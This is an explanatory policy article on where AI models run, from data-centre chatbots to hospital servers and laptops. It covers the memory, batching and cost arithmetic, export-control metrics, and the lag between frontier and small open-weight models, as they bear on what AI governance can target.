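# Which AI deployment scales governance should target, from cloud services to consumer devices

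## Where AI models run and what a rule can take hold of

The deployment scale of an AI model is the size and ownership of the hardware that runs it for users. This hardware ranges from data centres with thousands of specialised chips, through servers that hospitals, banks and ministries keep in their own buildings, to phones and laptops. AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Much of it so far targets the large data centres where a few companies run the most capable models. But a model can later run elsewhere, and anyone drafting a rule has to decide which machines, companies and uses the rule should cover.

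### One request at three scales

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a language model and asks for a list of the medicines the patient takes.

If the doctor uses an online chatbot, the notes travel over the internet to a data centre. The company behind the chatbot, the model provider, keeps the model's files to itself. It can log the notes, refuse the request or close the doctor's account. When it changes the model, every user gets the new version, and when it withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can use it. The provider often rents its machines from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing power by the hour. A regulator who wants a change therefore has to deal with only one company, or perhaps two. Most people reach the strongest models this way, largely because shared servers spread the cost of the chips across many users.

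The hospital could instead download a model and run it on a server on its own premises, so the notes never leave the building. The hospital's IT staff hold the files, and only they decide whether to install a newer version or delete the old one. The developer can publish a correction but cannot install it on the server. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, count this as a benefit to the user, who can keep the same version for as long as they like without depending on anyone outside. A regulator would have to deal with every hospital that runs such a model, which in a large country could be thousands, although hospitals have known addresses and are already licensed and inspected.

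When the model runs on the doctor's own laptop, the doctor holds the files and can use it without anyone else knowing. Only the doctor can replace or remove the model, unless it came with software that updates itself. A regulator would therefore have to reach every owner of a capable laptop. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally hosted models as "less monitorable or not monitorable" and list unobserved malicious use among the risks.

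The organisation that controls a model may not own the hardware it runs on. A hospital, for example, may rent a machine in a cloud provider's data centre and load a model of its choice onto it. The hospital controls the model, but the provider can switch the machine off.

### Training, inference and weights

The files in the example contain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, developers run enormous quantities of text or other data through it and adjust the weights until its predictions improve. Using the finished model to answer a request is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a leading training run uses tens of thousands of chips, while one copy of the finished model runs on perhaps a few dozen. Yet so many people send requests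 that inference takes most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its AI workload.

Weights are just data, so copying them costs almost nothing. A developer that publishes them for anyone to download has released an open-weight model. It cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can change the model's behaviour with further training at a small fraction of the original cost. Hackers or an insider can still steal weights that a developer keeps private.

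"Compute governance, as currently practised, is a governance of training," according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use. ("Compute" means computing power and the chips that supply it.) The big, visible spending happens in training, so rules aimed at it need to reach only a few firms. Their weakness is that a model's abilities are not fixed when training ends. Users can get more out of the same weights by letting the model reason for longer, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best, sometimes at a cost comparable to that of a small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as these methods improve, the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

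### Why size decides where a model fits

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The sum is simple:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly publish a model's parameters, or weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits by rounding each number more coarsely. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 GB and fits on one gaming card with 24 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits needs about 1,000 GB, or 13 data-centre chips with 80 GB each.

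| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB (one 80 GB data-centre chip) | 32 GB (one 80 GB data-centre chip) | 16 GB (one 24 GB gaming card) |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (25 data-centre chips) | 1,000 GB (13 data-centre chips) | 500 GB (7 data-centre chips) |

These figures cover the weights alone. Solaiman and colleagues add around 20 percent for working memory. The small model then needs about 19 GB, which still fits on the gaming card, and the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs 15 chips. Long inputs need more memory. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, they calculate 810 GB for the weights at 16 bits and another 123 GB to handle the longest input the model accepts. That requires 12 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $25,000 each when they wrote. A hospital might be able to afford that, but few people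 would spend that much on a home computer.

Chips also gain memory over time, but more slowly than they gain speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that memory on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 3.3 years, while speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled in less than a year and a half. The H100 (2022) has 80 GB and the B300 (2025) has 270 GB, so four B300s could hold the weights of the trillion-parameter model.

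Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to about 4 cuts the model to roughly a quarter of its size and usually loses little accuracy. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared coding models at 16 bits with their smallest 4- or 8-bit versions. Quantisation cut the memory for weights by a factor of 2.7 to 3.6, and when each model had 50 attempts at a problem, with checks to pick out a working answer, accuracy changed by at most 3.1 percentage points. The memory saved can also be used to run a larger model. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was more accurate, smaller and faster than a 4-billion-parameter one at 16 bits. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that at 3 and 2 bits the damage was too great for extra parameters to make up.

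*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested the hospital case directly by measuring several open-weight models before and after quantisation. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 95.3 to 92.1 percent and its peak memory fell from 148 GB to 54 GB. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lost one point of accuracy and needed 20.5 GB of memory, so the model on the hospital's server could also run on a gaming computer at home.

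In the same tests, Llama 3.1 70B dropped to 65.1 percent at 8 bits, and another 70-billion-parameter model fell from 94.8 to 11.2 percent, even though 8 bits should be gentler than 4. *Towards Green AI* (2026), which compared a range of quantisation methods, found 8 bits reliable and 4 bits riskier. The method, and how well it suits the particular model, probably matters as much as the number of bits. This complicates governance, because a safety test on the developer's original does not establish how a compressed copy behaves, and the person who compressed it may be the only one able to check.

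### Counting compute: FLOP and TPP

Lawmakers who write rules about compute measure either an amount of computation or a chip's speed, and the two are easy to confuse.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number in a training run roughly indicates how large the run was. Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ FLOP as a training-compute threshold, the total above which a law's duties apply. Sastry and colleagues put the peak speed of an H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of it. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 10,000 years to reach the threshold and a cluster of 20,000 would need a little over six months, so nobody would reach it on a laptop or by accident.

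Total processing performance, or TPP, is the measure of chip speed in US export controls. The Commerce Department published the definition in the Federal Register (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's score is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is one of the limits in the rule. A chip that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores the same, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting speeds at a shorter bit length. The H100's speed of 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers already counts each step as two operations, so its score is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

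U.S. export rules still use TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 if their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and chip, is also below a set limit.

The 2023 rule already distinguishes between scales. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, and it places lighter restrictions on faster chips of that kind. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the aim was to spare chips that buyers could not easily put into data centres to train large AI systems. This approach makes sense for training, but TPP is a poor guide for inference because its formula omits memory, which determines whether a model fits on a chip at all.

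### What a rule can aim at

Rules could target up to six things involved in the doctor's request. A rule about compute might restrict who may buy certain chips, or require a report on a large training run. Cloud providers might have to verify who their customers are. Model providers might have to test a model before offering it, watch for misuse and report accidents. The deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own work (here the hospital), might have to train its staff and keep records. Lawmakers can also set conditions for the model itself, such as a test it must pass before anyone publishes the weights. They can regulate the use by punishing fraud or a breach of patient confidentiality, whatever machine the offender used.

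Not every target exists at every scale.

| Target | Online chatbot | Hospital server | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Thousands of chips in a few known buildings | A few chips in a server room | One chip from a shop |
| Cloud provider | Usually involved | Absent, unless the hospital rents its machine | Absent |
| Model provider | Controls every copy | Has control only until release | Has control only until release |
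| Deployer | The hospital, if it lets staff use the chatbot | The hospital | Nobody, if the doctor acts alone |
| The model itself | One version, which the provider can change | A copy that the hospital can alter | A copy that the owner can alter |
| Its use | The provider can observe it | The hospital can observe it | Only the owner can observe it |

Compute has had the most attention of the six, and Sastry and colleagues give the standard explanation. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because only a few firms supply it. All four properties describe data centres better than smaller machines.

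A large AI cluster is detectable because it fills a building and draws tens of megawatts, whereas a laptop running a model looks like any other laptop from the outside. Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it. A cloud provider can therefore cut off a customer, but nobody can do the same to someone running a model on their own laptop. Compute is also quantifiable because chips have rated speeds and inspectors can count them. Gaming cards have rated speeds too, but they are used much of the time to render games, so their combined speed is a poor measure of how much AI computing they do.

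Supply is the least clear-cut. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs over 90 percent of the graphics chips that go into data centres. Manufacturing is also concentrated for smaller devices, since in 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips of every kind, but ownership is more spread out. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule on all high-end chips would cover more than a hundred times as many chips as a rule on data-centre AI chips alone. Most of them would be in devices that have nothing to do with frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

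They therefore advise governments to leave consumer-scale hardware out of compute rules, partly to protect privacy, and accept that such rules will do less about small deployments, especially when the weights are public. They do not conclude that governments should regulate only how people use AI. They argue that copies are hard to find once they spread, and that some harms, such as the design of a new pathogen, can reach far beyond the machine that produced them. If that is right, the difficulty of policing laptops is a reason to act earlier, while only one company has the weights.

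## Why most people reach frontier AI through cloud services

Running a model locally may be expensive even when its weights fit on the machine. Much of the work a chip does to answer one person can serve many others at the same time, but only a company with a steady stream of users can take full advantage of that. The leading American companies also keep the weights of their best models private, so nobody outside can run those models on their own hardware.

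### How one reading of the weights serves many users

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's active weights (in most simple models, all of them) from memory again, and it uses each one only briefly. Memory is slow compared with arithmetic, so with a single user the chip's arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that memory limits these models more than arithmetic does.

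Batching uses the waiting time. The chip gathers requests from several users, reads the weights once and computes the next token for each request.

A model with 80 billion parameters at 4 bits each has 40 GB of weights. An H100 reads 3.35 TB from memory per second, so it reads all the weights in 40 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 12 milliseconds. Each reading produces one token per user, so a single user gets about 84 tokens a second. If 64 users share each reading, each still gets about 84 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 5,400 tokens a second in total.

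The gain has a ceiling because the arithmetic grows with the number of users. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, written at the research group Epoch AI, gives a simple formula for one chip:

time per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

The first term is the time for reading the weights and the second is the time for arithmetic. If the H100 reaches its rated 990 trillion operations per second, the two times are equal at about 74 users. The table shows the formula's results for the example, along with the cost of the chip at Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour.

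| Users sharing each reading | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Chip rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | $6.63 |
| 16 | 84 | 1,340 | $0.41 |
| 64 | 84 | 5,360 | $0.10 |
| 128 | 48 | 6,190 | $0.09 |

Someone who rents the chip alone pays about 64 times as much per token as someone who shares it with 63 others, and gets the same speed. Beyond 74 users, each extra person slows everyone down and the cost per token stops falling.

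### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is the memory that each conversation needs. The chip stores intermediate results for the text so far, called the key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token. Users share the weights but not these caches. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB at 128,000. If the model in the example needed as much, an H100 with 80 GB could hold the weights and about 30 of the shorter conversations. The chip would also have to read all the caches at every step, so each user would get about 42 tokens a second, for a total of just under 1,300. That is still 15 times what the chip produces for one person.

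Real chips also fall short of their rated memory speed. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, with one user at a time. In the main test, the H100 reached only 27 percent of its ideal speed, while the much slower L4 reached about 81 percent. Part of the H100's loss came from delays in launching the computation's many small steps, and a software change that removed most of this delay made it about 1.26 times faster. The L4 took 17 milliseconds per token with weights compressed to 4 bits, while the H100 took 12 with uncompressed weights and the software change. A lone user would hardly notice that difference, even though the H100's memory is 11 times as fast. Much of the value of a top data-centre chip appears only when many people share it.

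Frontier models do not fit on one chip, so their chips must also exchange results at every step. Erdil's fuller model includes the time this takes. The companies behind the best-known models do not publish the models' sizes, so *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) used four stand-ins. It calculated that, at 8 bits per parameter, the smallest workable set-ups would need between 8 and 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

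Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's documentation for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the chips have to hold about 1,400 GB but read only about 52 GB to produce one user's next token. Reading less data makes the model faster for people who run it alone, but they still need enough memory for the whole model.

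Splitting the model into experts also raises the number of users that batching needs. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and the choice varies between tokens. If the choices were spread evenly, 64 simultaneous users would bring each expert little more than one token at a time, so they would rarely share a reading of the same expert's weights. Each expert would need about 3,600 simultaneous users to serve 64 at once. A popular chatbot easily has that many people waiting for an answer at the same time, but a hospital is unlikely to.

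A provider could gather bigger batches by making people wait, but *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) points out that the need for quick replies also limits batch size. Work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising an archive overnight, suits large batches better.

### Idle chips and electricity

The rents in the table are calculated for a chip that is in use all day. A doctor who owns one and uses it for half an hour a day also pays for the other 23 and a half hours. An online service can fill those idle hours with other people's requests, especially if its users live in different time zones.

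The same problem affects electricity. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) measured the energy that small models used to turn written instructions into settings for a computer network. Serving 64 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per request by a factor of 3.2 to 20.2, with a median of 6.1. But at 10,000 requests a day, or about seven a minute, idling accounted for 81 to 97 percent of the chip's electricity. A hospital server with light traffic would probably also use most of its electricity while idle.

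Comparisons of energy use between data centres and personal computers give mixed results. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ran large open-weight models on a Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB of memory. The Mac used 5.9 to 10.3 watt-hours per question, against an estimated 1.6 for cloud models. In *As We May Search* (2026), by contrast, a laptop running a 7-billion-parameter model used 0.027 watt-hours per query, against a rough estimate of 0.4 for a cloud model. Neither comparison is exact, because the cloud figures are estimates and the local and cloud models differ.

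In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran identical models on consumer and data-centre chips. The data-centre chips gave at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt, even without batching requests. A given model therefore probably uses less electricity in a busy data centre, but a small model on a laptop can still use less than a large one in the cloud. Efficiency helps explain why people rarely run the largest models at home, but it is a weaker explanation for why they send easy questions to a data centre.

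### Why companies keep the best weights private

Training is expensive, and a company that publishes a model's weights lets competitors sell access to it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4 percent of revenue. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models but offer their most capable systems only through services they control.

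A company short of chips may instead decide to publish its model's weights. Three days after presenting Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the compute to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets other companies spread the model by running it in their data centres, while Moonshot can keep selling its own access. American export controls on chips make this approach more attractive to Chinese developers. If Chan is right, most users will still reach the model through a data centre, even when its weights are public.

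### How people reach AI

ChatGPT's user count is the clearest measure of cloud use. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 900 million in February. More than 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report from December 2026 that cites Bloomberg.

These are OpenAI's own counts, and they probably overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (December 2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The study counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts, or two devices and no account, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Adding the totals for rival chatbots would increase the double counting, because many people use more than one. Still, unless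 the double counting is enormous, hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT.

Evidence on use at work is more limited. OpenAI claimed more than 9 million paying business users in February and, according to CTV News, more than two million business customers in July. Neither figure measures how many employees use AI in other ways, including on their employer's own servers.

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a survey that the research firm and Mozilla ran in May 2026 of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Open models were used by 79 percent and closed ones by 71 percent, with half using both. Only 51 percent of those who used open models had put them into a finished product or service, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Developers seldom blamed the quality of the open models and complained more about deployment, maintenance and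 the cost of infrastructure, which a hosted service handles for its customers. The share who had put closed models into a product or service rose to 73 percent at companies with more than 1,000 employees, while the share for open models stayed below 60 percent at companies of every size, so money and staff alone do not seem to remove the obstacles.

For models on people's own machines, no good measure exists. The available substitutes all count something else:

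- **Published models.** Hugging Face (2026), which runs a large site for sharing models, charts how many model repositories organisations create. This measures supply.
- **Downloads.** One person can download a model ten times and never run it, and a company can download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. A download can also end up on a rented server.
- **Software.** Tunguz, an investor in Ollama, a program for running open models, claims that 85 percent of the 500 largest American companies use it. One curious employee may be enough to put a company on such a list, and Ollama also has a cloud service.
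- **Developer surveys.** The programmer dfberry, in *Developer Experience Insights from the State of AI Survey*, discusses a survey with over 7,000 respondents. It has a small section on local AI, but dfberry complains that it blurs who made a model, who provides it and where it runs.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured what local models could do rather than what people do with them. They gave about a million single-turn questions to models small enough for a powerful personal computer, and at least one model could handle each of 88.7 percent of the questions. That figure assumes the user always picks the best local model for the question, and the best single model managed about 71 percent. For everyday chat, a model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model. The test therefore did not directly compare local models with the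 best private models on those questions. The 88.7 percent figure also excludes long tasks in which an AI agent takes many steps, although the researchers report similar patterns in a smaller test of such tasks.

People could therefore move much of their ordinary use to their own machines, but according to the researchers, most of it still goes to the cloud. One likely reason is that opening a website is easier than choosing and installing a model.

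### Open weights in other companies' data centres

Open-weight models can be popular without people running them on their own devices. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to companies hosting models. According to NeuronFeed, which summarises an updated Mozilla report, the seven models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in July 2026 all had open weights, yet all of those requests went to hosting companies' computers. OpenRouter's figures also cover an unusual group of customers, since they leave out anyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic.

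Kimi K3 is the extreme case. Anyone may download it, but serving it takes at least eight servers with eight chips each, according to NeuronFeed. The weights alone would fit on six of Nvidia's B300 chips, so a smaller set-up may work for a few users, but it would still cost far more than a home computer. In practice, nearly everyone has to use a model like this through a cloud service.

When a hosting company runs an open-weight model, the host, not the developer, can log requests and close accounts. A customer whom one host turns away can try another, or rent chips and run the model without a host. A rule for hosts would cover much open-weight use if it applied to all of them. A later section covers what could be required of companies that rent out chips.

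### Assistants that use both

Some assistants split the work between the user's device and a data centre. A small model on the phone or laptop handles easy requests, such as shortening an email, and the software sends harder ones to a larger model on a server. The user may not notice which model answered.

Apple Intelligence, introduced in 2024, uses a model with about 3 billion parameters on the device and a larger one on Apple's own servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute, according to Apple's technical documentation from that year. Apple says that the servers keep no user data after answering and that even its own staff cannot read the requests. The owner of a data centre therefore cannot always see what people ask, although it can still change the model or switch it off.

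Dividing work between local and cloud models could save a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sent each question to a suitable model. It used 60 to 80 percent less energy, compute and money than a cloud service that handled 16 requests at a time. A version that chose the right model only 80 percent of the time kept about four-fifths of the savings. These figures come from a simulation, so they don't show how well a commercial product would choose.

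An assistant that runs partly on a phone and partly in the cloud is easier to regulate than a model downloaded on its own, because one company usually supplies both parts and can update them. But the company may have no record of requests handled on the phone. If device models improve, phones will handle more requests, including some that a provider can now check for misuse.

### A few companies between users and the strongest models

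For now, most people use the strongest models through a few companies, so a rule for those companies can reach hundreds of millions of people. The technical reasons for this concentration are fairly durable, because batching is most efficient for providers with the most simultaneous requests. The commercial reasons depend on company strategy and could change if just one company decided to publish its model weights.

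*AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says that wider deployment takes more compute and is likely to have more impact, good or bad. That makes sense for harms that build up over many users, such as bad medical advice from a popular chatbot, but less so for harms that a single person can cause. Someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few hours of private access to one capable model.

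Even if most people use cloud services, those who do the most damage may not. A criminal has a reason to avoid a service that keeps logs, and if only one user in a hundred ran models privately, that could still be more than ten million people. On the other hand, a criminal who wants the most capable model may have to risk using a cloud service, perhaps under a false name. It is hard to tell from reports of misuse whether more criminals use cloud services or private machines, because providers can look for abuse on their own services but cannot see what happens on private machines.

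## How quickly frontier abilities reach hardware people own

Models that fit on one gaming graphics card match the test scores of the best cloud models about 6 to 12 months later. Epoch AI published this estimate in August 2025, and newer figures suggest the lag is roughly unchanged. The lag in useful work is probably longer, because small models may do worse on tests their developers could not prepare for, and long tasks need more computing power than a home machine can easily supply.

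### What fits on one gaming card

Epoch AI first worked out how large a model the best gaming card of the time could hold:

memory = weights + key-value cache + overhead

Weights stored at roughly 4 bits take 0.54 bytes per parameter. Epoch AI allowed another 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 7 percent more than a GB.) On these assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 4090, with 24 GB, holds a model of about 27 billion parameters. The RTX 5090, with 32 GB and a price under $2,500, holds about 40 billion. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs the RTX 5090, because Epoch AI reserves more memory for the conversation than the 20 percent that Solaiman and colleagues add.

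Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models below the limit with the best models of any kind, using four measures. GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests, including those two. LM Arena ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's best scores over time and calculated how many months apart the lines were on average.

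| Measure | o1 (December 2024, cloud only) | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025, fits on a gaming card) | Grok 4 (July 2025, cloud only) | Average lag of small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 75 | 74 | 87 | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 84 | 82 | 87 | 7.3 months |
| Intelligence Index | 52 | 51 | 68 | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | 1,398 | no score | 1,428 | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75 on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. A little over seven months later, LG released EXAONE 4.0, whose 32-billion-parameter version scored 74. The owner of a gaming graphics card could then run a model that scored about as well as the best cloud model had the previous winter. By that time, the best cloud models had improved too, and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 87.

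The lag was longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four based on people's preferences. Small models were also catching up there, gaining about 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size, and it considers the two results consistent. On any one test, the best open model of any size is at least as good as the best small one, so its lag can't be longer than the small model's. The 22-month figure therefore probably comes from different tests or an earlier period.

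### The lag in 2026

Most of the 2026 studies cover open-weight models of any size, and the best of those are far too big for a home computer. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model at that time was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months for the period since January 2023. The gap also grew slightly on Epoch AI's own index, from about 7 points to 8. This method favors open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap for 2026 is six months.

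*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The gap on release day has shown no steady trend: it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026.

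The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take about 550 GB even at 4 bits each.

Raschka's dates also give a minimum lag for models that people can run at home. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* covers roughly the sizes that fit on an RTX 5090. The highest scorer, Nanbeige4.3-33B, has 306 points on the Progress Index. Amazon Ergo has 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 reached 177 days before Raschka's measurement. Some closed model must have reached 306 by then, so the small model was at least 177 days behind.

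Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) points to a similar lag. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had the same Intelligence Index score as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Both results are consistent with the 6-to-12-month lag of 2025.

Open models' lag behind the frontier in hacking may have shrunk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short security tasks and on simulated company networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a different set of cyber tests. The two organisations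 use different methods, so it is hard to tell whether the lag has grown again.

The lag for open models of any size has changed by a month or two in either direction, which is no more than the differences between methods of measuring it. For models that fit on a gaming graphics card, there is no good evidence that the lag has changed.

### Falling size and falling prices

Another way to measure the spread of AI is to track how large a model must be to reach a fixed level of ability. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) did this with more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models above a given average score and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold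 in a year. It also fell substantially at the four other levels he checked, from 30 to 50 percent.

At that rate, a 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming card could match a 300-billion-parameter model from the year before. But the tenfold figure describes middling models, because it is based on a score of 35 percent, well below the leaderboard's best of 52 percent. The figure may also partly reflect which models people upload. If hobbyists upload many modified copies of a good small model, the size Puri measured falls even though nobody has made a better model. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the figure probably describes 2024 better than 2025.

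*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best model that one type of computer, a MacBook Pro, could run. The top score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47 in the 24 months to May 2026. The article calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, but the scores themselves are more informative than the doubling time, because a model with 40 points is not twice as capable as one with 20.

Prices have fallen quickly too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest price on the market. They had prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and fitted this equation:

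log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years

The logit stretches out scores near 0 and 100 percent, where each extra point is harder to gain or lose. The number c describes how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. With natural logarithms, a c of −1.6 means the price falls fivefold in a year, and −2.3 means tenfold. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When the researchers included all models, the price fell roughly half as fast.

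Rates of decline varied widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the researchers had just 21 data points and could not rule out that there was no progress.

These cloud prices reflect savings from sharing chips, and competition between providers can lower them without any technical progress. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any host can offer, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining improvement, from better models and software, was about threefold a year. This part matters most for home users, because a model that needs less computation for the same answer costs less to run on any hardware.

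### Why smaller models keep improving

One cause, according to Epoch AI, is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns from worked answers instead of discovering the method itself. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published a model of the same size and family, trained on outputs from its much larger R1, that scored 62 and needed no new hardware. But the larger model has to exist first, so small models that improve this way will usually trail the large ones.

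Developers have also become better at training models to reason before they answer. On the Progress Index, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 262 without reasoning and 303 with the most reasoning, at the same size. According to Epoch AI, open-weight developers have scaled up their training about as fast as their closed competitors, which gives developers better large models to use as teachers for small ones.

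Quantisation then makes the weights small enough for a gaming card. The cards have also improved, but more slowly. Going from 24 GB to 32 GB of memory raised Epoch AI's limit on model size by about half, from about 27 to 40 billion parameters. Much of the recent progress on home computers must therefore have come from the models. Someone who bought a good card in 2025 can run better models every few months without buying anything else.

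### Who benefits from greater efficiency

Cheaper AI helps both people with a gaming card and companies with a hundred thousand chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes between an access effect, which lets more people afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get better performance from the compute they already have. Since large owners start with more compute, they are likely to reach new abilities first and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

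Work on the access effect concerns the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to inference. In Epoch AI's data, the effect brought o1's score to models that run on a gaming card in seven months. Over the same period, the best cloud score rose from 75 to 87.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in prices. Reaching a given benchmark score became much cheaper, but the cost of running a whole benchmark on the newest models stayed flat or rose, because developers had used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer.

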